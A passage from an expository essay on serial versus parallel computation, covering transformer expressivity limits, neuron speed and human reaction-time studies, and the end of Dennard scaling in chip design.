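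The case that mathematical questions must be solved in order is weaker. Liu and colleagues note that a school word problem can be drawn as a graph of arithmetic steps, which resembles the circuit value problem with numbers in place of bits. But P-completeness describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, and a school problem has only a handful of steps. The theorem that Fortnow mentions shows that even long calculations have shallow circuits if they only add and multiply and the degree of the resulting polynomial stays moderate.

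Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which neural networks learned to control a simulated human body. A network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, even though it had about a hundredth as many weights. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because deep and wide networks also differ in how easily they learn.

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove some of it in each of many steps. A new theorem shows that adding steps does not help these models solve serial problems, even though the steps run in order. If the network that performs each step is limited to TC⁰, then any problem the model can solve with high probability is also in TC⁰, no matter how many steps it takes.

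The proof uses an earlier result that the model's error shrinks in proportion to d/T, where T is the number of steps and d measures the complexity of the output. If the output is a single token, d stays the same however long the question is, so a fixed number of steps makes the error small enough. Each step is a pass through a network of fixed depth, so the total depth is also fixed. Consistent with this, one diffusion model for text did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. The theorem does not cover poorly trained networks, or outputs that become more complex as the problem grows, such as text that includes all the intermediate results.

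### Why transformers train in parallel

Nearly all current language models are transformers. An older type, the recurrent network, reads a text one token at a time and updates a summary after each one, so it must process a training text in order. In a transformer layer, each token draws directly on all the earlier ones. Since the whole training text is available from the start, a GPU can process every position in a layer at the same time. The longest chain of steps that must be done in order therefore depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text.

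Transformers process all the tokens in a training sequence in parallel, which makes training fast but limits what one forward pass can do. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describes a proof by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that transformers can only solve problems in TC⁰. The paper also notes that nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC⁰. Claims that a transformer cannot solve a particular problem therefore usually depend on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

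*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses a task in which the input is a shuffled list of arrows that form two separate chains, and the model must find the end of the chain that contains a given point. If the conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this at every length without writing intermediate text. Yet the problem is not inherently serial. In each round, every point can replace its arrow with one that reaches twice as far, so ten rounds are enough for a chain of about 1,000 points. The limit on a single forward pass would therefore rule out even some problems that can be solved quickly in parallel.

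These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a real model with 80 layers might well have room for ten rounds of doubling. Rule 110 is much harder to fit in. To predict 1,000 steps in 80 layers, each layer would have to advance about 13 steps. Each cell's result would then depend on 27 cells, including itself, which have 134 million possible patterns.

### Chain of thought

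When a model writes intermediate text, every later pass reads that text and can build on the earlier results. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that has a circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens. In effect, the model writes the value of one gate at a time, looking up the values it needs in earlier tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers with a polynomial number of such tokens can solve exactly the problems in P.

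The model has to write these tokens in order, so it loses some of the speed the design was meant to provide. Training on existing written reasoning remains parallel because all the intermediate steps are available from the start.

Parallel guessing can replace a short chain of thought, but not a long one. Suppose a model always picks its most likely token and writes ten tokens, each either 0 or 1, so there are 1,024 possible texts. If 1,024 workers take one text each, every worker can check in a single pass whether the model would have chosen each token in that text. Exactly one text passes, so the workers find the result without waiting for ten passes in a row. For 100 tokens, this would take about 10³⁰ workers. Liu and colleagues point out that the work needed to guess how a sequence of decisions will unfold also grows exponentially.

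### Looping and padding

Designers can also add depth without making the model write anything. A looped transformer does this by sending its data through the same layers several times before it answers. Padding tokens, which are blank tokens added to the input, add width rather than depth by giving the model more room to store intermediate results.

*Looped Transformers* (2026) summarizes a 2025 result by Merrill and Sabharwal on combining padding with looping. With a fixed number of layers and no looping, a model stays within TC⁰ even with a polynomial amount of padding. If the model also loops about log n times, it can solve everything in TC¹, and with log² n loops it can solve everything in TC². If the number of loops can be any fixed power of log n, the problems such models can solve are exactly those in NC.

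*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) adds that if the model's numbers have a fixed number of digits however long the input is, looping gives a slightly weaker series of classes, AC¹, AC² and so on, whose circuits have no majority gates. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) studies models that mix transformer layers with a kind of recurrent layer whose updates can be grouped, like the running totals above. With padding, these hybrids can solve everything in NC¹ without looping.

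| Method | How the number of passes in sequence grows with input length n | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, with padding | Stays at one | TC⁰ |
| One pass of a hybrid model, with padding | Stays at one | At least NC¹ |
| Looping, with padding | As log n | TC¹ |
| Looping, with padding | As any fixed power of log n | NC |
| Chain of thought | As any fixed power of n | P |

For an input of a million tokens, log n loops means about 20 passes, while a chain of thought that grows in proportion to n might take a million. Looping could save a great deal of time on problems that parallelize well but can't be solved in one pass. On P-complete problems, the number of loops would still have to grow faster than any power of log n, unless P equals NC. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

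### Shortcuts and approximations

Liu and colleagues concede that their claims are about the worst cases of a problem, and that a parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up in practice or give an approximate answer that is good enough. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow makes a similar point about P versus NP: even if no efficient method solves every case, existing programs may work fine on the cases people care about. Liu and colleagues add that for problems harder than P, the total amount of work is a bigger obstacle than the need to do it in order.

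Some cases of a serial problem are trivial. A Rule 110 row of all zeros never changes, so nobody needs to compute 1,000 steps to predict the result. In other cases, workers can prepare pieces of the answer in advance. The splicing method for simulating molecules, described in the previous section, works because a molecule often stays close to one shape for a long time and returns to earlier shapes. A piece of motion that one worker has already computed is therefore likely to fit somewhere in the sequence. A trained neural network may also have stored many answers in its weights, but as with the tables for Rule 110, the number of cases to store can grow exponentially with the number of steps skipped.

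Approximation can shorten a chain of steps when the details of each step don't matter to the result. An engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and density without tracking its molecules. Liu and colleagues give the example of a decision-making program, which can often choose well while ignoring rewards more than a fixed number of steps ahead.

Approximation doesn't work when small differences grow. Suppose each collision makes an error in a billiard ball's position ten times larger. An error of a billionth of the ball's width then grows to the full width after nine collisions, so a rough prediction of the ball's position soon becomes useless. The decision problems that Liu and colleagues constructed are also hard to approximate, because even a nearly optimal choice requires the long computation.

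## The brain: slow neurons working at once

Neurons are very slow. Each one takes a few thousandths of a second to respond to its inputs, so a long chain of steps that depend on one another takes the brain a long time. Yet people recognize a face or a word in well under a second. The brain is the standard example of many slow parts making up for their lack of speed by working at once, although this works much better for some kinds of thinking than for others.

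### Neuron counts, firing rates and delays

*A neuroscientific hypothesis on the physical nature of consciousness* gives the usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the brain, with 11.5 to 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, its folded outer layer. The neurons connect at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, or roughly 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron.

A neuron signals with a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels along a fiber called an axon. At the synapse, the junction with the next neuron, the spike usually releases a chemical that raises or lowers that neuron's voltage. By textbook figures, crossing the synapse takes half a millisecond to a millisecond, and the receiving neuron then takes several more milliseconds to add up its inputs and fire. Thick, insulated axons carry spikes at up to about 100 meters a second, and at that top speed a signal crosses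 15 centimeters of brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Thin, bare axons carry spikes at about one meter a second, so the same trip takes 150 milliseconds.

Some specialized neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, but *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the average in the mammalian cortex at only a few. Even at one spike per neuron per second, 100 trillion synapses would receive about 50 trillion signals in half a second. The brain can do a lot of work in that time, but only at a small depth.

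### The 100-step argument

The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard turned this into an argument in 1982. As Feldman (1986) restates it in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, people react in a few hundred milliseconds on a wide range of tasks, which is about 100 times as long as a neuron takes to switch. If each step takes 5 milliseconds and a response takes 500, the response can involve at most 100 steps in a row. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* contrasts this limit with the millions of steps needed by the best AI programs for such tasks, which were also less general.

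Feldman used the argument to rule out theories in which the brain runs something like an ordinary program, fetching and carrying out one instruction at a time, because that would be too slow by many orders of magnitude. He also estimated that one neuron can send another only about five bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet. Neurons therefore cannot pass complicated descriptions to one another, and most of what a person knows has to be in the pattern and strength of the connections, which is why models of this kind are called "connectionist".

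Parallel work has limits too. About a million fibers leave each eye. Feldman estimated that a brain with a separate neuron to detect a line between every possible pair of points would need about a trillion neurons, ten times as many as the human brain has.

Feldman illustrates how memory could work within these limits with a deliberately oversimplified network by Lokendra Shastri. It has units for foods, for properties such as taste and color, and for values such as salty and pink. Each stored fact also has its own unit, which is connected to one food, one property and one value and switches on when any two of them are active. When "ham" and "has taste" are activated, only one fact unit receives two signals, and it activates "salty". Activating "salty" and "pink" with the matching properties activates "ham". All the fact units respond to their inputs at the same time, so retrieval takes the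 same few steps however many facts the network holds.

The figure of 100 is approximate. If neurons take 10 milliseconds per step, 50 steps fit into half a second. Each step may also do more than Feldman assumed. According to *Information processing in living systems* (2014), a spike could carry up to ten bits if its timing mattered to within a few milliseconds. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* describes neurons as too noisy for codes that depend on precise timing, but Zheng and Meister cite an optic nerve fiber that signals with a precision of one millisecond. Neither correction brings the number of steps close to a million.

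The argument also covers only the steps between a question and its answer. A brain has already had years to adjust its connections, much as workers could prepare tables for Rule 110 in advance.

### Recognizing an animal in 150 milliseconds

The 100-step argument relies on reaction times, which include the time it takes to move a hand. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, measured the visual part separately. They showed people new photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only if the picture contained an animal. The participants were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds.

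Meanwhile, the researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The average signals for pictures with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared. By then the brain must have done enough visual processing to tell the two kinds apart. At 5 milliseconds per step, that allows about 30 steps, well below Feldman and Ballard's limit.

The real number may be even smaller. The route from the eye to the neurons that respond to whole objects crosses perhaps ten layers of neurons, so each layer has about 15 milliseconds. A neuron firing 100 times a second produces one or two spikes in that time. According to an abstract in the *Proceedings of the Jacques Monod Conference*, the signal must travel essentially in one direction, because there is no time for loops, and one spike per neuron has to be enough. The researchers built a simulated network that worked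 this way, and it could accurately locate faces in photographs.

Practice does not shorten the process. *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization* (Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues, 2001) reports that people who trained on the same photographs for three weeks sorted new pictures just as fast as the familiar ones. This suggests that the number of processing stages is fixed and that familiar pictures do not skip any.

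The timing also agrees with recordings from single neurons. Rufin VanRullen reports that neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys respond to particular objects after about 100 milliseconds, and that scalp recordings in humans show responses after 150 to 170 milliseconds. He also reports that people's conscious reports match their responses only after about another 100 milliseconds. The 150-millisecond signal therefore doesn't show that a person has fully identified the animal, or even noticed it. Deciding whether a picture contains an animal is also a yes-or-no choice, which is much less than fully describing the scene.

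Artificial networks provide independent evidence that recognition needs few steps. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, has eight layers. Zheng and Meister point out that it has 650,000 units, about as many as there are neurons in a few square millimeters of cortex.

A few wide steps may not be the best way to recognize objects. A method that needed 1,000 steps in sequence would take a brain about five seconds, so it is unlikely to have evolved even if it used far fewer neurons. It might be useful on a faster machine.

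### Why neurons are slow

The usual explanation for low firing rates is that spikes take a lot of energy. During a spike, sodium ions flow into the neuron, which then uses energy to pump them out. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated in 2001 that spikes and their effects at synapses account for about four-fifths of the energy that a rodent's gray matter uses for signaling. Later work found that mammalian spikes use less energy than they had assumed and attributed much of the energy use to synapses instead, but a synapse uses most of this energy only when a spike arrives.

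Peter Lennie made a similar calculation for the human cortex in 2003. He concluded that its energy supply allows an average of about one spike per neuron every six seconds, and that possibly fewer than 1% of the neurons can be highly active at the same time. His average rate is well below the few spikes a second that Zheng and Meister give, so the average is uncertain.

The brain uses about 20 watts. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* attributes about 3 watts of this to computing and communication. If that power grew in proportion to the firing rate, a brain whose neurons fired 100 times as often would need 300 watts for computing and communication alone, about three times what an adult's whole body uses at rest.

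Energy also helps explain why each step is slow. A neuron's voltage can change faster when ions pass through its membrane more easily. To halve the response time, the membrane has to let through twice as much current, so the cell must pump out about twice as many ions even when it isn't firing. Low firing rates don't explain the slow response, since a neuron that fires once a second could in principle respond within a microsecond.

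A synapse stores a value, its strength, and applies it to each signal it receives. A GPU keeps most of its weights in separate memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units, which can take more energy than the arithmetic itself. The brain avoids this transfer, but each synapse can work only with its own stored value. An arithmetic unit on a chip handles billions of different values a second, while a synapse may handle one signal a second, so the brain needs trillions of synapses. Some writers on AI conclude that slow neurons are a worthwhile trade-off, because with only 20 watts available, a huge memory that works slowly is more useful than a small one that works fast.

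This argument has several weaknesses. Storing values next to the arithmetic saves energy at any speed, because signals travel a shorter distance. Neurons may also be slow because of the materials that cells can make. A metal wire carries signals at more than half the speed of light, over a million times as fast as the fastest axon, and no animal has evolved one. With such wires, a much faster brain might have evolved that used the same 20 watts.

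*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* claims that the brain is close to a physical limit. It compares the 3 watts with the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing information can take, and calculates an efficiency of 79%. But the calculation counts every new stretch of a neuron's voltage as erased information. The paper puts the limit at 2.37 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase about 10²¹ bits a second, or around a million per synapse. A spike carries perhaps two to ten bits, so the 79% depends almost entirely on how one counts erased information, and the paper itself calls the limit a rough reference.

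Bodies may be another reason for the slow pace. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) discusses the finding that brain rhythms have similar frequencies across mammals, even though brain volume varies several thousandfold. A few thick, fast axons may make up for the longer distances in large brains. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles set this pace, because muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals and commands to them have to arrive within similar windows of time. If so, an animal with a much faster brain would still have to wait for its limbs to move, which would use up most of the time saved. This explanation is more speculative than the energy one, and the two are compatible.

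### Two decisions at once

Although the brain works in parallel, people slow down when they have to make two decisions at once. In a typical experiment, a participant hears a tone and, a moment later, sees a letter. The participant says whether the tone was high or low and presses the key that matches the letter. Each task is easy and takes well under a second, and the two use different senses and muscles. Yet the closer together the tone and letter come, the longer people take to respond to the letter. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

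In the standard explanation, each task consists of perceiving, choosing and moving, and a person can make only one choice at a time. If perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 150 and moving 100, either task alone takes 350. When the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the participant has perceived it by 150 milliseconds but is still choosing a response to the tone until 250. The second response therefore comes 100 milliseconds late. The delay is 150 milliseconds minus the gap between the signals, and it disappears once the gap reaches 150.

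This model also predicts that if a faint letter takes an extra 50 milliseconds to perceive, the second response should be 50 milliseconds later when the gap between the signals is long. When the gap is short, it should be no later, because the participant would have spent that time waiting anyway. Harold Pashler and James Johnston tested this in 1989 and found that a fainter letter had a much smaller effect when the signals were close together. Participants evidently perceived the letter in parallel with the first task but had to wait to choose a response.

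Practice can remove much of the delay. In 2001, Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported that after several practice sessions, some people could do a visual and a spoken task together with almost no slowing. Either their choices had become so quick that they rarely overlapped, or they no longer needed the shared stage. The limit is therefore clearest for decisions people have not practiced.

Longer thinking seems to follow the same pattern. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one at a time, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage. A listener at a party can follow only one conversation, even though the ears and the early stages of hearing process all the sounds together.

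### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate the rate at which people express information, based on how many outcomes they choose among and how long they take. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. How hard the typist strikes the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

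They also looked for tasks that don't depend on quick fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player first studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one champion needed 5.5 seconds to take in which one he had been given, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Other tasks give similar figures:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing random binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
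| Playing Tetris at the top rank | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognizing objects, over half a second | 30 to 50 |

These figures depend heavily on what one counts. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits a second for the sounds but only 13 for the words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* treats estimates of this kind as accurate to about an order of magnitude, so "ten" is best read as between five and fifty.

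The estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement, as Sauerbrei objected, though he told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Jiang makes the related point that the rate for solving a Rubik's cube includes choosing which face to turn, but not the grip, muscle coordination or corrections by touch. Jiang also considers it an open question whether the brain forms plans faster than the body can express them. The estimates cannot settle this question because they all come from people using their ordinary senses and muscles.

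The figure is also weak evidence about whether thought is serial or parallel, because it measures how much a person expresses, not how much computing that took or in what order. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 30 legal moves expresses about five bits, or 0.03 bits a second, however hard the player is thinking. A vast parallel search that ends in one choice would also produce a low rate. The dual-task experiments and the studies of chess players are better evidence that deliberate thought is serial.

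The brain also seems to have enough neurons to do more at once. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many findings about simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimeter of cortex. A fruit fly flies, navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. Meister told Scientific American that the reason people cannot have 1,000 thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery". One suggestion is that brains evolved to steer a single body, which can only go one way at a time. Another is that switching rapidly among thousands of small tasks uses most of the neurons.

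The brain's organization imposes this limit even on some tasks that could be done in parallel. For example, examining several chess moves is easy to divide among processors, unlike the inherently serial problems in the previous section.

### From recall to long reasoning

Arithmetic shows how soon people have to switch from fast, parallel recall to a slow sequence of steps. Most adults can recall in about a second that 7 × 8 is 56. Few remember 47 × 86, so most have to work it out. One way is to calculate 40 × 80 (3,200), 40 × 6 (240), 7 × 80 (560) and 7 × 6 (42), then add the results to get 4,042.

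This takes four multiplications and three additions, so the work is seven steps. The multiplications do not depend on one another, and the products can be added in pairs, so the depth is only three and four people could finish in three rounds. One person, despite having tens of billions of neurons, normally does all seven steps in turn and has to remember the earlier results while working on the later ones. People can multiply much longer numbers on paper than in their heads because they can write those results down, but they still do one step at a time. A calculator also saves the time these steps take, because it does them outside the brain.

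## Dennard scaling and why it ended

Limited energy may be one reason neurons fire so slowly, and it also limits the speed of chips. A chip turns all the electrical power it uses into heat, which a fan can remove only so fast. The National Research Council's *Power Is Now Limiting Growth in Computing Performance* (2011) puts the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per chip. In 1974, engineers at IBM described a way to make transistors smaller, faster and more numerous without producing more heat per square millimeter. The industry followed this method loosely for three decades, until it could no longer keep lowering the voltage as the method required.

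### Where the power goes

For most of this period, nearly all of a chip's power went into switching. When the output of a circuit changes from 0 to 1, electric charge flows onto the wires and transistors connected to it, and when the output changes back, the charge drains away. Capacitance, C, is the amount of charge this takes per volt, so reaching V volts takes a charge of CV. Supplying that charge at V volts takes an energy of CV². Half of it becomes heat on the way up and the other half on the way down. For a whole chip running at f clock cycles per second, this gives:

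dynamic power = activity × C × V² × f

Here C is the total capacitance of the chip, and activity is the share of it that goes through this change in an average cycle. Voltage has the largest effect because it is squared. Kim, Austin and colleagues (2003) point out in *Leakage Current* that halving the voltage cuts dynamic power to a quarter at the same clock speed, but also cuts the chip's maximum speed by more than half.

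### The rule of 1974

In the usual type of transistor, current flows through a channel of silicon between two contacts. An electrode called the gate lies above the channel, with a thin layer of insulator between them, and the voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. (The logic gates of the earlier section are small circuits, each made of several transistors.)

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, divided all the dimensions of a transistor by the same factor κ, including the thickness of the insulator. They also divided the voltages by κ and multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. (This κ has nothing to do with the one in Gunther's formula.)

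The electric field in the transistor is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by a factor of κ, so the field stays the same and electrons move through the channel at the same speed as before. Since the channel is κ times narrower, the current I falls by κ. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the insulator's thickness. The area falls by κ² and the thickness by κ, so capacitance also falls by κ.

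A transistor's delay is roughly the time its current takes to move the charge CV, which is CV/I. Since C, V and I have each fallen by κ, the delay falls by κ and the clock can run κ times as fast. The power per transistor then follows from the formula for dynamic power:

1/κ (capacitance) × 1/κ² (voltage squared) × κ (frequency) = 1/κ²

Each transistor also takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so κ² times as many fit on the chip. The two effects cancel, so power per unit area stays the same.

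A typical new generation of chips had a κ of about 1.4. Under the rule, a chip of the same size would have twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as fast, and produce no more heat. It could do about 2.7 times as much switching per second. Any program would benefit from the faster clock, including one whose steps all had to run in order.

To test the rule, Dennard and colleagues made two sets of transistors that differed in size by a factor of five, with insulators 100 and 20 nanometers thick (a nanometer is a billionth of a meter). After they rescaled both axes by five, the curves of current against voltage for the two sets nearly matched.

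They also identified two things that do not improve as components shrink. One is wire speed. A wire that is κ times smaller in every dimension has κ times the resistance and 1/κ of the capacitance, so a signal takes just as long to cross it, even though the transistors have become faster. The other is the small current that flows through a transistor when it is off, which eventually ended the rule.

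### Shrinking at a fixed voltage

Suppose engineers shrink the transistors by κ but cannot lower the voltage. If they still raise the frequency by κ, the power per transistor changes by 1/κ × 1 × κ, so it stays the same. With κ² times as many transistors, the power per unit area rises by κ². If they leave the frequency alone, the power per transistor falls by κ and the power per unit area rises by κ. For κ = 1.4, each quantity changes by these factors:

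| Quantity | Voltage falls, frequency rises | Voltage fixed, frequency rises | Voltage fixed, frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1.96 | 1.4 |

With the voltage fixed and the new transistors as busy as the old ones, a 100-watt chip would therefore need 196 watts after one generation if its clock speed kept rising, and 140 watts if it stayed constant. Both are above the limit for air cooling, so designers have to use a smaller chip, lower the clock speed or leave more of the transistors idle at any moment.

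If designers want a faster clock at the same total power, they can use only half the chip's area. They then have the same number of transistors as before, running 1.4 times as fast, and lose half the benefit of the shrink.

Some textbooks give a steeper rise in power per unit area when voltage is fixed. One table in Kogge (2011), *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, shows it rising by a factor of κ³, or 2.7 for κ = 1.4. A fixed voltage across a smaller transistor creates a stronger electric field, which in the simplest model drives more current and lets the frequency rise by κ². Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, assumed that speed rises only by κ, because strong fields also make it harder for electrons to move along the channel.

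### Voltage in practice

Chipmakers never followed the ideal rule exactly. They kept processors at 5 volts until the early 1990s, because other common chips used 5 volts and heat was not yet a serious problem. Meanwhile, the feature size, roughly the size of the smallest details on a chip, fell from about 2 micrometers to just over half a micrometer.

Engineers could accept this because they had just found another way to save power. Older circuits used power all the time, but the CMOS circuits that replaced them in the 1980s used almost none except when switching. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues estimate in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar older one. If the clock speeds up in proportion, a fourfold shrink at a fixed voltage raises power per unit area 16-fold, which more than cancels this saving.

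Voltage then began to fall, but sources disagree about how fast. According to Horowitz and colleagues, it fell roughly in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometer, until the 130-nanometer generation of the early 2000s. *CPU DB* (Danowitz and colleagues, 2012), which uses a Stanford database of 790 processors, finds that it fell only in proportion to the square root of feature size. Dennard, Cai and Kumar report the same square-root trend over a longer period. Part of the difference may come from the starting point. In *CPU DB*, processors moved to 3.3 volts at 0.6 micrometers, where a rate of 10 volts per micrometer would give 6 volts.

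If voltage falls with the square root of size, V² falls by a factor of κ instead of κ², and power per unit area rises by a factor of κ each generation. Chipmakers accepted the extra heat because a higher voltage made circuits faster and less sensitive to electrical noise. It also let them more gradually reduce the voltage at which a transistor turns on, which kept leakage small.

Dennard scaling therefore ended gradually, so sources date its end differently. Kogge puts it in 2004, when voltages had nearly stopped falling and chips had reached the limits of cooling. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* puts it in 2007.

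### Leakage and the voltage floor

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a level called the threshold voltage. Below the threshold, an energy barrier holds back the electrons in the channel, but a few always have enough heat energy to get over it. The resulting current, called subthreshold leakage, flows even when the chip is idle.

The number of electrons that get over the barrier falls exponentially with its height. The thermal voltage kT/q sets the scale, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature it is about 26 millivolts, so lowering the threshold by that much lets through about 2.7 times as much leakage current. Lowering it by 60 millivolts lets through ten times as much, because 26 × ln 10 is about 60, and lowering it by 100 millivolts lets through 10^(100/60), or about 46, times as much.

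These figures are for an ideal transistor. In a real one, only part of a change in gate voltage reaches the barrier. To account for this, the National Research Council multiplies the figures by about 1.3, which raises the 60 millivolts at room temperature to nearly 80 and gives about 95 at 100 °C. Its rule of thumb is a tenfold increase in leakage for each 100 millivolts.

The thermal voltage depends on temperature and not on the size of the transistor, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce it. Dennard and colleagues pointed this out in 1974. They considered dividing the absolute temperature by κ as well, but that would have changed how easily electrons move, and they concluded that chips at room temperature would have to tolerate the problem. It was not urgent then, because their full-size transistor had a threshold of about 2 volts.

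Thresholds later fell to about 800 millivolts, where leakage was still negligible. Kim and colleagues give typical thresholds of 450 millivolts for the 180-nanometer generation and 350 for the 130-nanometer. By the Council's rule of thumb, lowering the threshold from 800 to 350 millivolts increases leakage about 30,000-fold for a transistor of the same width.

Suppose a 100-watt chip with a threshold of 350 millivolts loses 1 watt to leakage, and engineers keep following the ideal rule with κ = 1.4. In the next generation, the threshold falls to 250 millivolts, and each micrometer of transistor width leaks ten times as much current. Total transistor width rises by a factor of 1.4, but the supply voltage falls by the same factor, so leakage power rises tenfold, to 10 watts. It reaches about 52 watts after a second generation and about 168 after a third, more than the whole chip used at the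 start.

Engineers could instead lower the supply voltage and keep the threshold the same, but this makes the transistors slower. Kim and colleagues give the maximum frequency as proportional to (V − V_th)^1.3 / V, where V is the supply voltage and V_th is the threshold voltage. With a threshold of 0.35 volts, lowering the supply from 1.2 volts to 0.86 (a factor of 1.4) reduces the frequency by about 28%. Shrinking the transistors by the same factor raises it by 40%, so the two effects almost exactly cancel. The new chip has twice as many transistors and uses about 30% less switching power, but its clock is no faster. It can do more work in parallel, but a long chain of steps still takes the same time.

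Raising the threshold voltage reduces leakage but requires a higher supply voltage to keep the same speed, which increases switching power. Horowitz and colleagues report that total power is lowest when leakage power is about 30% as large as switching power, although anything from 20% to 100% is nearly as good. Once chips had reached this point, lowering both voltages further would have raised their total power at a given speed. According to Dennard, Cai and Kumar, fast chips reached it at the 90-nanometer generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts.

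The voltage floor thus results from a trade-off, and chips can run at voltages far below it if speed matters less. At very low voltages, small differences between transistors also have a large effect on their speed and can make memory circuits unreliable.

### Electrons passing through the insulator

The ideal rule also makes the gate's insulating layer thinner in every generation. By 2004, the most critical layers in a transistor were only five or six atoms thick, according to The New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*. Electrons can pass through a layer this thin by quantum tunneling, even when they lack the energy to get over the barrier it forms. Tunneling grows exponentially as the layer gets thinner, so it added a second leakage current, between the gate and the channel.

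A thicker layer would stop most of the tunneling, but it would also weaken the gate's control over the channel. That control depends on the capacitance between them, which is proportional to k/t, where t is the layer's thickness and k (the dielectric constant) describes how its material responds to an electric field. A material with five times the k of silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, gives the same capacitance at five times the thickness.

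In 2003, Kim and colleagues expected that such "high-k" materials might bring gate leakage under control by 2010. Chipmakers started using high-k hafnium compounds in 2007 and could then keep shrinking transistors. These insulators reduced the tunneling current through the gate but did not change the thermal voltage, so electrons still got over the barrier in the channel. Supply voltages therefore stayed close to 1 volt.

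### Where clock speed came from

Clock speeds rose partly because transistors got faster and partly because designs improved. To separate the two effects, engineers measure a clock cycle in gate delays. One gate delay is the time a simple logic gate takes to switch four others like it. Faster transistors alone would have left the number of gate delays per cycle unchanged, but the National Research Council reports that it fell from 60–90 at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 in 2003 and 2004.

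*CPU DB* estimates that if clock speeds had risen only as fast as logic gates, processors in 2012 would have run at about 500 megahertz. The Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, with slower transistors.

Some of the difference came from better circuits for common operations. A simple circuit for adding two binary numbers, for example, passes a carry from each digit to the next, so 32 digits take 32 steps in a row. A more parallel circuit can combine the carries in a few rounds, much like the running balance in the earlier section, and finish well within a shorter cycle.

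Much of the rest came from pipelining, which works like an assembly line. The processor handles each instruction in stages, such as fetching it, working out what it means and carrying it out. While one instruction is in the second stage, the next is in the first. More stages mean less work in each, so the clock can run faster. Intel's 80386, from 1985, had two stages, and the 2004 version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30.

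Suppose an instruction needs 60 gate delays of work, and storing the result at the end of each stage takes another 3. The clock speed and the time per instruction then depend on the number of stages as follows:

| Stages | Gate delays per cycle | Clock speed relative to one stage | Gate delays from start to end of an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 1.0 | 63 |
| 2 | 33 | 1.9 | 66 |
| 5 | 15 | 4.2 | 75 |
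| 20 | 6 | 10.5 | 120 |
| 30 | 5 | 12.6 | 150 |

With 30 stages, the clock is 12.6 times as fast and the processor can finish up to 12.6 times as many instructions per second, but each instruction takes more than twice as long from start to finish. Pipelining is therefore a form of parallel work inside a single core, and it needs a steady supply of instructions that do not have to wait for one another.

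Programs often interrupt that supply when they choose between two courses of action. If the processor predicts the wrong one, it has to discard the instructions it started early and refill much of the pipeline, which takes more cycles when the pipeline is longer. Designers can pass a result to the next instruction as soon as it is ready, so that a chain of simple additions doesn't have to wait for the full length of the pipeline. But part of the increase in clock speed still did not make serial work faster.

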